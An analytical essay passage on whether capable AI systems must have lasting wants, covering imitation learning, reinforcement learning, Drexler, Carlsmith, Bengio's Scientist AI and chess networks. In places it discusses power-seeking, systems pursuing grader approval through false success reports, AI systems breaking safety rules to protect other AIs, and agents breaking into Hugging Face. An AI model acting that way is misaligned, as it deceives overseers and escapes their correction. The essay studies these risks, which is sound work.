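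The main experiment used five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in each episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and recorded how the others changed. It was then given one variable to maximize and used what it had found to choose the best way to do so. The learner trained only by predicting the expert's actions and never acted itself during training.

In every training episode, D had no effect on E, direct or indirect. Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act in episodes where D was the main influence on E, and told it to maximise E. It ran the experiments, detected a kind of link it had never seen, and used that link to score close to the best possible. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value of E, or choosing actions based on correlations.

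In another experiment, only five of ten variables mattered in any episode, and the learner was told which five. It learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

A similar test used Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. It played a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determines which object wins. The model isn't told which one. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the properties ever determined the winner. In a new game, Chinchilla could then discover by experiment that the third property determined the winner, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

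These results refute the idea that a system can learn to choose only by making choices. They don't refute the acquisition claim itself, which allows for a system that becomes disposed to steer while it learns. The finished learner does steer in a small way, because it finds out how to raise the variable it was told to raise, whatever the causal links are. As far as anyone has tested, it has no preference for which variable to raise when nobody has told it.

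Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge limits on how far this extends. Their causal networks were small and had no loops, and the learner had only a few possible experiments. They expect systems with some active training to develop more robust strategies. The training data also included an expert's experiments, which purely observational data would lack. Scientific papers and accounts of people fixing faulty programs do contain experiments, often with explanations, so human text is a better source than the phrase "passive data" suggests. But thinking of a variable that nobody has considered goes far beyond finding a new link among five variables.

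### Who did the exploring

A defender of the acquisition claim can reply that the expert had already done the difficult learning. The same reply applies to distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. When the passive Atari networks learned to copy their twins' estimates, they recovered much of the skill they had failed to learn from watching. They never played, but their twins had learned those estimates by playing.

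This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim. A student today can learn calculus from textbooks in a year, although mathematicians took generations to work it out. If the learner doesn't have to do its own exploring, the claim is only that someone or something must explore before anyone can know what the exploring reveals. That is true, but it leaves open who explores. One system could propose experiments, a technician could carry them out, and another system could learn from the results. This arrangement may work less well than a single system that does everything, because whoever proposes experiments benefits from having seen many earlier ones succeed and fail. The disadvantage could be large, but it doesn't make the arrangement impossible.

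Distillation also has limits. If a student network is too small to represent what its teacher does, Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis applies, and its errors can grow with the length of the output. A student that imitates its teacher's actions may also pick up the teacher's persistence along with its knowledge. For example, a student distilled from an agent that keeps working around cancelled orders may well do the same.

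### What reinforcement learning adds

Language models are useful for studying this question because developers usually train them passively first and then let them act. The contrast is unusually clear in R1-Zero, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek produced by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. During this stage, a simple rule scored the model's answers, and DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of long reasoning. Over thousands of training steps, its written reasoning grew from a few hundred tokens (fragments of text) per answer to about ten thousand, and its accuracy rose on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

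One interpretation is that R1-Zero learned new skills by trying things out. Another is that the base model could already reason this way but seldom did, and reinforcement learning only selected for reasoning learned in prediction training. Yue and colleagues (2025) defended the second interpretation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had many.

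Reinforcement learning can help a model solve more problems when it gets one attempt at each, but fewer when it gets many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Reinforcement learning raises this chance to 90% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 54%. With a hundred attempts per problem, the base model solves more than 99% on average and the trained model solves 60%.

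If this interpretation is right, it counts against the acquisition claim for these skills, because passive learning supplied them and reinforcement learning made them dependable. One reason for caution is that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random a thousand times per problem would be right at least once on about 63% of problems. A correct answer after so many attempts is therefore poor evidence of skill unless someone checks the reasoning.

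The other reason concerns long tasks, where selecting good steps can amount to a new ability. As with the enzyme project's twenty setbacks, the probabilities multiply. A base model that gets each of a proof's twenty steps right half the time will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, but if reinforcement learning raises that to 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Training has then made the proof practically achievable, even though the base model could already produce every step. This also helps explain how both interpretations can fit the same model, since people who look for new steps will find none even when the model finishes far more proofs.

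Reinforcement learning of this kind also requires some of the model's attempts at a problem to score higher than others. If they all score the same, the training procedure has no basis for strengthening one over another. What the model has learned passively therefore limits where the search can start, although long training on gradually harder problems could take the model far beyond that point.

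### How well language-model agents explore

If acting were the only way to learn to explore, models trained mostly on text should explore badly. Several studies have found that they do. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave language models three search problems with a limited number of queries, and compared their results with those of rules that take a few lines of code. In one problem, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. The rule for this problem uses four fifths of its queries on points spread along the whole curve, and the rest close to the best point found so far. The models tended to find a moderate hill early and use their remaining queries around it.

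The table gives the scores for GPT-5 with 36 queries, where 1 is the best possible.

| Problem | GPT-5 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find the peak of a hidden curve | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Find the best node of a tree with tempting dead ends | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible | 0.68 | 0.77 |

JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same number of queries among several separate runs and kept the best result. They proved that this can't help an ideal searcher on these problems, yet it helped the models. Each run starts afresh, without the ideas from earlier runs, so the improvement suggests that committing too early to one idea caused much of the models' difficulty.

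Other tasks produce the same pattern. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated work for 50 rounds, choosing each time between a better and a worse peer. Over 30 runs, the agents mostly settled on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps to explore an environment without a task. A fixed model then attempted tasks there using what they had found. Sometimes the exploration was so poor that this model did worse than it did without any.

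Some evidence suggests that training on reasoning helps. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested five models on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones, and only about 1.3% of combinations work. Most of the models did worse than human players, but o1 did not. However, in the tests by JafariRaviz and colleagues, GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three problems when it reasoned at length.

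The evidence from exploration doesn't clearly support either side. GPT-5 was trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so its failures can't be attributed to passive learning alone. The models studied by Pan and colleagues and by JafariRaviz and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explore better. A critic of the acquisition claim can point out that these models had broad skills even though they explored worse than a few lines of code, and a defender can answer that the skill they lacked is the one original research requires.

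The simple rules explored better than GPT-5 did, and a scaffold could run one of them and leave the model to interpret the results. This works when someone has already laid out the options, as with points on a curve. In the search for a plastic-eating enzyme, much of the difficulty is working out what the options are, and no known simple rule does that.

### Interaction, search and the disposition to steer

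The argument from learning combines three things that can occur separately. The first is interaction, in which the learner's actions affect the data it learns from. The second is search, in which the training procedure tries many behaviours and strengthens those that score well. The third is a disposition to steer outcomes, which belongs to the finished policy and is the only one of the three that resembles an early form of wanting.

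| System | Interaction | Search by the training procedure | Steering by the finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network rewarded for labelling X-rays correctly | Yes, because its labels determine its rewards | Yes | No, it labels whatever image it receives |
| The racing driver that learns from an expert's corrections | Yes | No, the expert supplies the right action | Yes, towards staying on the track |
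| The active Atari network | Yes | Yes | Yes, towards points in one game |
| The imitator that learned to experiment | No | No | Yes, towards the variable it is told to raise |

The X-ray network matters most for the claim of necessity. Its training involved trying things and keeping what worked, but the trained network did not have to do the same. Natural selection is a larger example of such a process. It tested countless variations in the real world over millions of years, and one of its products was Fabre's wasp, which follows a fixed routine.

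Yudkowsky could reply that an X-ray network and a wasp have narrow skills, and that skill and steering become harder to separate as skills become general. When tasks are long and varied, no fixed routine will do well enough, so training that selects for high scores will favour policies that form hypotheses, notice when a plan has failed and try something else. This is plausible, and R1-Zero's growing chains of reasoning may be an early example. It is a good reason to expect that reinforcement learning on hard tasks will tend to produce steering. Showing that steering is necessary would also require evidence that the same skills can't be acquired any other way, and the imitation results suggest that they can, at least when people have already recorded those skills.

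Passive training doesn't guarantee a passive system. The imitator never acted or received rewards in training, but it still learned to run experiments and pursue a goal because the expert it imitated had done so. A company that trained a model only on laboratory records would still have to check whether the model had learned to pursue the goals of the chemists in those records.

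## Whether the target must be the system's own

Suppose the enzyme project did need steering, and the AI system did it. The system may still have no lasting target, only one that the brief gave it and that it holds only while the brief applies.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares explains why he expects a standing target by making a second claim, which he admits to supporting with even less argument than the first. The claim is that a system trained to achieve X has to behave as though it wants something, but need not want X. He expects it to want "a tangled web of correlates", meaning various things that went along with X during training.

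His evidence comes from humans, who want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. In the conditions in which humans evolved, these wants produced a strong tendency to leave descendants, and aliens watching early humans might have said they acted as if they wanted to maximise their genetic fitness. The invention of birth control made it clear that humans had been steering towards something else.

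An AI system's wants could go unnoticed in the same way as long as they led to the same behaviour as the trained target. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what people want during training won't necessarily do anything like that if it becomes more capable.

### How far evolution supports the inference

Humans show that a process selecting for one outcome can produce a creature that pursues others, though a single case can't show how often this happens. The standing-target claim also requires the resulting wants to last from task to task. Evolution is weaker evidence on this point, because it favored lasting wants for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

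An early human whose desire for food disappeared at the end of each task would have died. A system trained on thousands of simulated projects, each with its own brief, is under nearly the opposite pressure. A permanent desire to make enzymes would help on projects that required an enzyme and hurt on all the others, so training would tend to remove it.

Varied training would not remove a want that helped with every project. Food and warmth, for example, helped early humans whether they were hunting or raising children. In the simulated projects, the nearest equivalents might be a larger budget, more computing time or a grader's approval. A system that had come to want these for their own sake might score as well as one that sought them only when the project needed them. Soares's claim is most plausible for wants of this kind.

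The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises another difference in an essay on the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Natural selection could not have given early humans a desire for genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. A language model has some grasp of helpfulness and honesty from its prediction training, so later training can build motives from those concepts. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. But if AI systems have a concept of the intended target that early humans lacked, the human case probably exaggerates how far training will miss.

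### What AI development selects for

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that people expect intelligence to come with self-preservation because every intelligence they have known evolved. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An organism that dies without reproducing passes nothing on, so the need to survive shaped every ability that animals have.

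AI developers instead select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, designs that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably produce useful systems. None of these choices rewards a system for continuing to exist. While a failed organism is gone, even a half-trained network that performs badly contributes to training, because its errors determine the next adjustment.

Drexler calls the default result responsive agency, meaning that the system applies its intelligence to a task when somebody prompts it or gives it a role. He accepts that systems doing complex work will benefit from lasting knowledge and skills, but he denies that this requires a lasting self. For example, many copies of a deployed system can share parameter updates from their combined experience, so the knowledge can last even if no individual copy does.

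He allows that AI systems could pursue goals of their own. He uses the term "contingent agency" for goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that comes from particular conditions, such as reinforcement learning, the imitation of goal-directed people, designs that maintain a goal, or economic pressure. He thinks developers and governments can do something about these conditions, whereas a drive inherent in intelligence would be much harder to counter.

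This is a good argument against expecting a system to have an animal's drive to survive. It is less effective against Soares, who never says that developers select systems for survival. His argument requires only that training rewards results and that some lasting want helps to produce them. Drexler replies that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. He is right about what the training rewards, but the finished system may still pursue something that went along with winning. The human case illustrates this gap between the reward and the learned want.

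The word "default" also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to make agents better at long tasks, so a risk that Drexler classes as contingent may be common in practice. Even if it is common, it is still contingent, and that is enough for him to reject the claim that capable systems *must* have standing targets.

Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, leaving them somewhat less fit for the wild. He doesn't find this reassuring, because social media algorithms optimised for engagement have caused addiction and polarisation while doing what their makers selected them to do. He worries about AI systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want. If such a system found ways to please its users across every task, despite varied obstacles, pleasing them would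 be a standing target in the behaviourist sense. Drexler's main worry may therefore include a mild form of what he says AI systems lack by default.

### Intelligence as a set of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had already described a way to get very general ability without a general agent, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a large and growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. The collection can include agents as one class of product, but progress doesn't depend on them. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

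The bounds matter because of an argument called instrumental convergence. Almost any lasting goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down, so systems with very different goals might all seek power. But if a service's goal is to test fifty candidate enzymes in a week with £5,000, controlling the company next year would not help it reach that goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* argues against the expectation that all intelligent systems will seek power by using the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, including a bounded one.

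*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the thesis that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the thesis that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. People often merge the two, but Drexler can accept the first and deny that the second applies to a system with no final goals.

In his 2025 essay, Drexler applies the model to large projects. Some AI models draw up alternative plans, others evaluate them, and people choose among the plans or ask for revisions. Other models carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, and still others report on the results. Drexler says each of these roles benefits from more intelligence. He also thinks that getting a system to accept correction stops being a special problem when revision is part of the plan.

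Under this arrangement, a company could pursue an enzyme for six months without any component keeping the enzyme as its target. But the components could still have other standing targets. If the same training gave all of them a leaning towards results that graders like, the planners would propose such results and the evaluators would prefer them. The limits on authority and resources would reduce the harm, but a person reading the reports might not notice the leaning.

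Drexler reviewed his model four years after publishing it, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought language models supported one of its main points, since they had learned a great deal "without striving and acting". But they also weakened his argument that packing many abilities into a single agent would be more complicated than building separate services, because one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. He also warned that models able to play many human characters could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour, and that a model playing such a role in effect becomes such an agent. In that case, the absence of a standing target provides little safety, because a prompt can supply a dangerous one.

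### Two meanings of "goal"

The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a similar view in *What Does AI Want?* and attributes much of the fear of AI to the ambiguity of the word "goal". The word can refer to an evolved creature's bundle of drives, which hold in every context and involve a sense of self and an impulse towards self-preservation. It can also refer to the narrow, short-sighted target that somebody assigns to a digital system for a particular context. People hear that an AI system has goals in the second sense and imagine that it has drives like an evolved creature's.

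Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else has no idea that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes have a stake in the deception because their future numbers depend on it. He says a deployed language model has no such stake, since its deceptions do nothing to spread it. He therefore considers its behavior only the appearance of deception, though he grants that the appearance can still be worrying.

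But the standing-target claim mainly concerns cases that fit neither of his categories. A system that tends to aim at passing tests on every project, whatever its instructions, has no sense of self or drive to survive, but nobody assigned it that goal either. How a system behaves is also a separate question from whether it has a stake in what it does. The company that receives a false report about its enzyme is misled whether or not the model has anything like genes that benefit from the report. Developers also decide which models to keep and build on partly by how well they perform, so a model's behaviour can affect its successors, though much more loosely than through inheritance.

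Boudry accepts that natural selection among self-replicating AI systems could eventually produce unified systems with drives of their own, and he supports a ban on releasing such systems. Readers of his essay replied that agents already pursue goals for increasing lengths of time, and one cited the OpenAI-driven agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pursuing a goal for a long time doesn't alone show that the goal is the system's own, because a system can pursue a supplied target for months. But these longer pursuits do make "narrow" and "short-sighted" poor descriptions of the goals people now assign to agents.

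### Goal pursuit as a subroutine

In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant objected that being able to pursue goals is different from having a goal. The participant thought that optimisation is useful as a subroutine, a part of a program that runs when called and then returns control, but that this is no reason to make it the top-level loop, which decides what runs next. A person can pursue an arbitrary goal for as long as she likes without devoting her life to it. An assistant could likewise work hard at whatever its users ask for without having a master plan of its own.

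Another participant replied that people answer questions because doing so serves their other goals. The participant thought that an AI good enough at answering sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and that "answer questions" was unlikely to be the main one.

Something has to decide when the subroutine runs, but a simple scaffold could do that. The reply is stronger if the top level has to be intelligent as well. A system left alone for six months needs some standard for deciding which difficulties to work on and which ideas to abandon. The brief can be that standard if the system interprets it faithfully, so even an intelligent top level doesn't need a standing target. But an intelligent top level gives any leaning the system has more opportunities to affect the result.

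One commenter in the same discussion described human wants differently. Some, such as those for calories and a normal body temperature, last a lifetime, but many others form and dissolve without producing any effort to preserve them. In a healthy economy, an apple-pie business may open when pies are profitable and close when they are not, and making pies never becomes a self-perpetuating aim. Someone replied that the business was only a means, and that its owner's wants for money and status would persist. In a follow-up, a commenter suggested that people mostly have something in between, which feels worth having for itself but changes with experience, like a Go player's sense of an elegant move. The commenter tentatively guessed that structures like this might be more likely to appear in AI systems than fixed utility functions.

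Most of Soares's human examples are lasting wants, which the need to stay alive could also explain. A chemist's determination to find a particular enzyme can organise years of difficult work and then end the day a rival laboratory publishes it. Her lasting wants may well explain why she became a chemist. But human skill at long projects depends largely on wants that people can drop, so the human case doesn't show that the target of a long project must itself be permanent.

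### What rewards on many tasks would strengthen

Christiano takes an intermediate position. He expects broadly rewarded systems to pursue reward, or something that tracks it. Training on many tasks discourages a fixed preference for enzymes, but if he is right, it might still leave a system with a lasting target.

Suppose a company trains a system on 10,000 simulated projects, ten for each of 1,000 briefs. Of the 10,000 projects, 200 are impossible, and none of those is about enzymes. The system gets one point for each project that a grader marks as a success. The table compares three equally skilled systems under graders who always catch false reports of success and under graders who never do.

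| What the system pursues | Points if graders catch false reports | Points if graders miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes, whatever the brief | 10 | 10 |
| Whatever the brief asks for | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| A grader's mark of success | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Pursuing approval scores higher than following the brief only when graders are careless, and training then favours it by 200 points. The resulting system would pursue approval whatever the brief, and in 98% of the projects it would behave exactly as an obedient system would.

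Christiano's claim covers systems that aim at reward itself and systems that aim at things that go along with it, such as passing tests or satisfied graders. Drexler would object that systems don't seek rewards, and in his 2023 review he noted that language models do not look for easier text to improve their scores. That objection addresses only the first kind of aim. How strongly training encourages the second depends on the grading and on which habits the network learns first. Christiano's argument therefore supports the conclusion that common training methods are likely to produce some standing target, but it doesn't show that skill requires one.

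### Keeping a long-task system safe

Byrnes gives three ways to avoid disaster even if Soares is right about long tasks. The system could want to act with integrity more than it wants its project to succeed, its desire for success could exclude turning against its builders, or humans could be kept in the loop. Byrnes thinks the second is sound in principle but is sceptical about it in practice.

Carlsmith's essay develops an approach similar to the one based on integrity. He argues that the goal should be AI systems that follow instructions safely, and that people do not need systems whose long-range goals they would be happy to see pursued without limit. He adds that a system might still end up with long-range goals, either by accident or because its developers wanted them.

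Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky and Soares's book as making an argument from accident, which is that a system with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy. The size of the mix matters a great deal. If each preference independently had a 5% chance of being insatiable, a system with fifty preferences would have at least one insatiable preference 92% of the time, while a system with three would have one 14% of the time. Carlsmith says the book offers no strong argument for expecting such a large mix. He adds that an insatiable preference need not control what the system does, because the system may dislike the means of taking power or fear the consequences of failing. One such preference is decisive only if taking power has almost no downside for the system.

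He takes the deliberate route more seriously, since companies will want systems that work towards results years away. But such goals are still limited in time, and a company may want them in only the copies it has assigned to long projects. He also thinks that the right kind of obedience is a test the system applies to each action. A person with a firm rule against lying will not tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. Similarly, the system would check whether an action follows its instructions now, and would accept a shutdown even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. It would pursue the enzyme for six months because its brief calls for that.

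Such a system does keep its disposition to obey across tasks. This isn't a standing target, because the system isn't trying to maximise obedience in the world. Carlsmith thinks that dispositions of this kind can also tolerate more error. In his example, a slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough for recognising cats in photographs, but trying to make the most cat-like image possible would push the concept to the point where the error matters.

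Carlsmith acknowledges several problems. A system that won't lie may still find a harmful plan that involves no lying. A valuable enough result will override the rule if it has too little weight, but too much weight makes the system too cautious to be useful. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. He wrote this shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic and was speaking only for himself.

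### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is trying to remove the standing target from the part of the system that has the knowledge. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a design built around a Predictor that only estimates how probable statements are. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that training assistants to please people in effect trains them to care about the consequences of their outputs. Imitation is another source of unwanted goals. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that it could explain cases in which AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so did not advance the goals their users had set.

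*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the design, which has two main features.

The Predictor's training data represent text as claims made by its author. If a chemist writes that an enzyme works at 20°C, the data record that the chemist made this claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Similarly, if someone writes a plea not to be switched off, the Predictor has to explain the plea as evidence about its author. Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep the Predictor from adopting the author's wishes.

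The other is consequence-invariant training, which can penalise the Predictor for a wrong forecast but never rewards or penalises it for what happens because people act on the forecast. Developers also can't choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy after release, since a forecaster can improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. As long as the published forecast of a rise is between 25% and 75%, the actual chance of a rise equals the forecast. Many different forecasts would therefore be accurate, and a Predictor could push the number towards 5 by choosing forecasts that make a rise likely at both 3 and −3. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways, so if it gives a rise a 70% chance at 3, it must give a rise a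 30% chance at −3. It therefore can't steer towards 5 from both 3 and −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They require this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly violate it.

Their main result limits the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with a guardrail withholding risky answers:

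P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

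Such figures are not measurements. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a Predictor had to understate a danger in thirty answers to cause serious harm, and each error had an independent probability of one in ten, all thirty would occur together once in 10³⁰ cases. But one hidden mechanism could cause all thirty errors, and their joint probability would then depend on how rare that mechanism is. Yudkowsky would presumably say that it is not rare among systems accurate enough to do original science. Bengio and colleagues answer that errors on this scale would reduce accuracy, which the training objective penalises, and that nothing in the training rewards the harm. They concede that an optimiser hidden in the network's parameters remains a concern.

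The theorem therefore shows what must be true for the bet against standing targets to succeed, but those conditions still need to be tested. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to check them. The 2026 paper specifies what converting raw text must achieve but does not supply a finished algorithm.

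### Asking a predictor for plans

As critics of oracles argue, even a Predictor with no wants may do much of an agent's reasoning when someone asks it for a plan. The head of the laboratory could give it a thousand possible experiments, ask how likely each is to lead to the enzyme, and run the most promising one, or have a short program do all this every morning.

Bengio and colleagues accept most of this. They say an honest Predictor will model planning and deception by others, and they assign any agency the system needs to explicit code that people can audit. Their guarantee doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that Scientist AI will have the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI. That could happen if the program selected a harmful plan because it was likely to produce the enzyme, and the guardrail failed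 to detect the harm. But the goal of producing the enzyme would still be a line in a program. If the design worked, it would refute the claim that general skill requires a standing target, even though someone could use it to build a dangerous agent.

The source of the thousand experiments is less clear. The Predictor could not rate every possible experiment, so something has to suggest promising ones. If the company trains a model to make suggestions and rewards it when they lead to an enzyme, the company brings back the kind of reward that the Predictor's training excludes. The company could instead train the model to suggest what good chemists would try, but then the suggestions may be no better than theirs.

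## What systems without evident wants would show

Scientist AI is still under development, but people who doubt Yudkowsky's claim can also point to existing programs that predict protein shapes or beat grandmasters at chess without any sign of wanting anything outside their task. Whether these programs count against Yudkowsky depends on which of the three claims they could refute.

### What a counterexample needs

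A counterexample has to be a learned system, because the claims are not about hand-written programs such as calculators. Its skill has to be general and reach the level the claim is about. It also has to lack the property that is necessary according to the claim, and this property differs among the three claims.

- A counterexample to the performance claim does hard, general, long tasks without steering. If a task is full of surprises, there is almost no room for one, because whatever finishes the task keeps returning to its target. There is more room if the task has few surprises or a single burst of thought can solve it.
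- A counterexample to the acquisition claim has general skills but had no disposition to steer before it learned them and has none afterwards.
- A counterexample to the standing-target claim steers well but has no standing target. A system that doesn't steer at all can't refute this claim, however skilled it is.

| Candidate | General? | Steers? | What it could refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein-structure predictor | No | No | The idea that every hard scientific skill needs steering |
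| A chess engine | No | Yes, towards checkmate | The idea that whatever steers well will resist interference of every kind |
| A base model | Yes | Not without a prompt that calls for it | The acquisition claim, if the model is skilled enough |
| A general agent that drops each goal when told to | Yes | Yes | The standing-target claim |

One real counterexample would refute the claim that capable systems *must* want things, but a correlation can hold despite many exceptions. Suppose researchers examine 100 systems. Of the 40 that are good at long tasks, 38 show wants, and of the other 60, six do. The two skilled systems without wants refute the "must" claim, yet the correlation between skill and wanting is still a very strong 0.84. That correlation wouldn't show that skill requires wants, because developers might be using one kind of training that produces both.

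A system without *evident* wants may still have some. Suppose someone thinks a system is 80% likely to have a standing target, then runs a test that detects 60% of such targets and gives no false positives. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to 62%.

### Narrow experts

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, uses the sequence of a protein's building blocks to predict the shape into which the protein folds. It learned to do this from known structures, and it does not act on its predictions. In the enzyme search it could supply the shape of every candidate, but it could not detect a contaminated sample or replace a supplier. Some very hard scientific problems can therefore be solved without steering outcomes. Soares could easily accept this, since he allowed that even a cure for cancer might come from fast trial and error.

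A chess engine is a better candidate because it plainly steers outcomes, though only against an opponent's legal moves. It does nothing to stop someone from overturning the board, which is a counterexample to the idea that a system good at overcoming one kind of obstacle will overcome every kind. But the engine receives only positions and cannot represent a person who interferes with the game. A general system could represent such a person, so the engine's inaction is weak evidence about how a general system would behave.

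### Chess in a single pass

One commenter on Soares's argument accepted it for tasks in which unexpected obstacles keep arising, but was less sure about tasks such as designing a rocket. A network might produce a whole design at once, the way a language model often answers a question. Engineers could then build a prototype, notice what their specification had left out, and ask the network again. The commenter understood Yudkowsky to find this implausible. On that view, good design means trying an idea, seeing it fail and changing course, whether in one's head or in a workshop, and this has the same structure as getting past obstacles in a long project. The commenter was not convinced, because a large enough network with enough data might do by trained intuition what people can do only by deliberate reasoning.

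Chess offers a small test of this, because chess programs traditionally choose moves by searching through sequences of future moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play without search. They took 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, a short program gets the network's prediction for each legal move and plays the one with the highest.

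This player reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

The player was still much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, a gap at which the weaker side would expect to score about 9% of the points. Looking ahead through search also greatly improved other networks that already played well without it. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero was rated 2292 when its network chose moves alone and 2858 when the network guided a search of 400 simulations per move.

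The design also separates skill from target unusually cleanly. The network only predicts how good each move is, and one line of code outside it sets the target by picking the move with the highest prediction. If that line picked the lowest instead, the program would play to lose using the same knowledge. This is close to Christiano's test of asking a system about X and then about Y.

A network that scores each position afresh could move from one winning position to another without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues set Stockfish's estimate to 100% whenever it had found a forced checkmate, however far off, so the training data don't favor a mate in two moves over a mate in ten. The network also sees almost nothing of the game's history and needs a workaround to avoid draws by repetition. Failing to finish a won game would be a small-scale example of the failure Soares expects from systems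 that don't keep returning to a target, but a few lines of code outside the network could fix it.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A chess network described as "without search" has no search program around it, but it might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this in Leela's policy network, which takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, because look-ahead should matter most in hard positions.

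Their main method was to damage the network's calculation in one place at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle, and then on a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. They copied the internal activity for one square of the board from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much the correct move's probability fell. Damaging the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had a large effect in the tenth layer, where it would typically cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Damaging the most important unrelated square would cut it only to about 37%.

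They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the later move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they applied the same method to a network with random parameters.

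These results are good evidence that Leela represents its own future moves and uses them to choose the present one, at least in hard tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares alternative lines of play, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. Cruz also found evidence that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly from position to position.

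This version of Leela learned passively, by imitating the results of searches that an earlier model had run. It learned to look ahead without playing a game during training. The earlier model did the exploring, so a defender of the acquisition claim can give the same answer as for distillation.

### When the plan does not decide the move

A network can find the right plan and not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen if its calculation had stopped at each successive layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first and the final output did not. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but later layers overrode it, usually replacing a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one.

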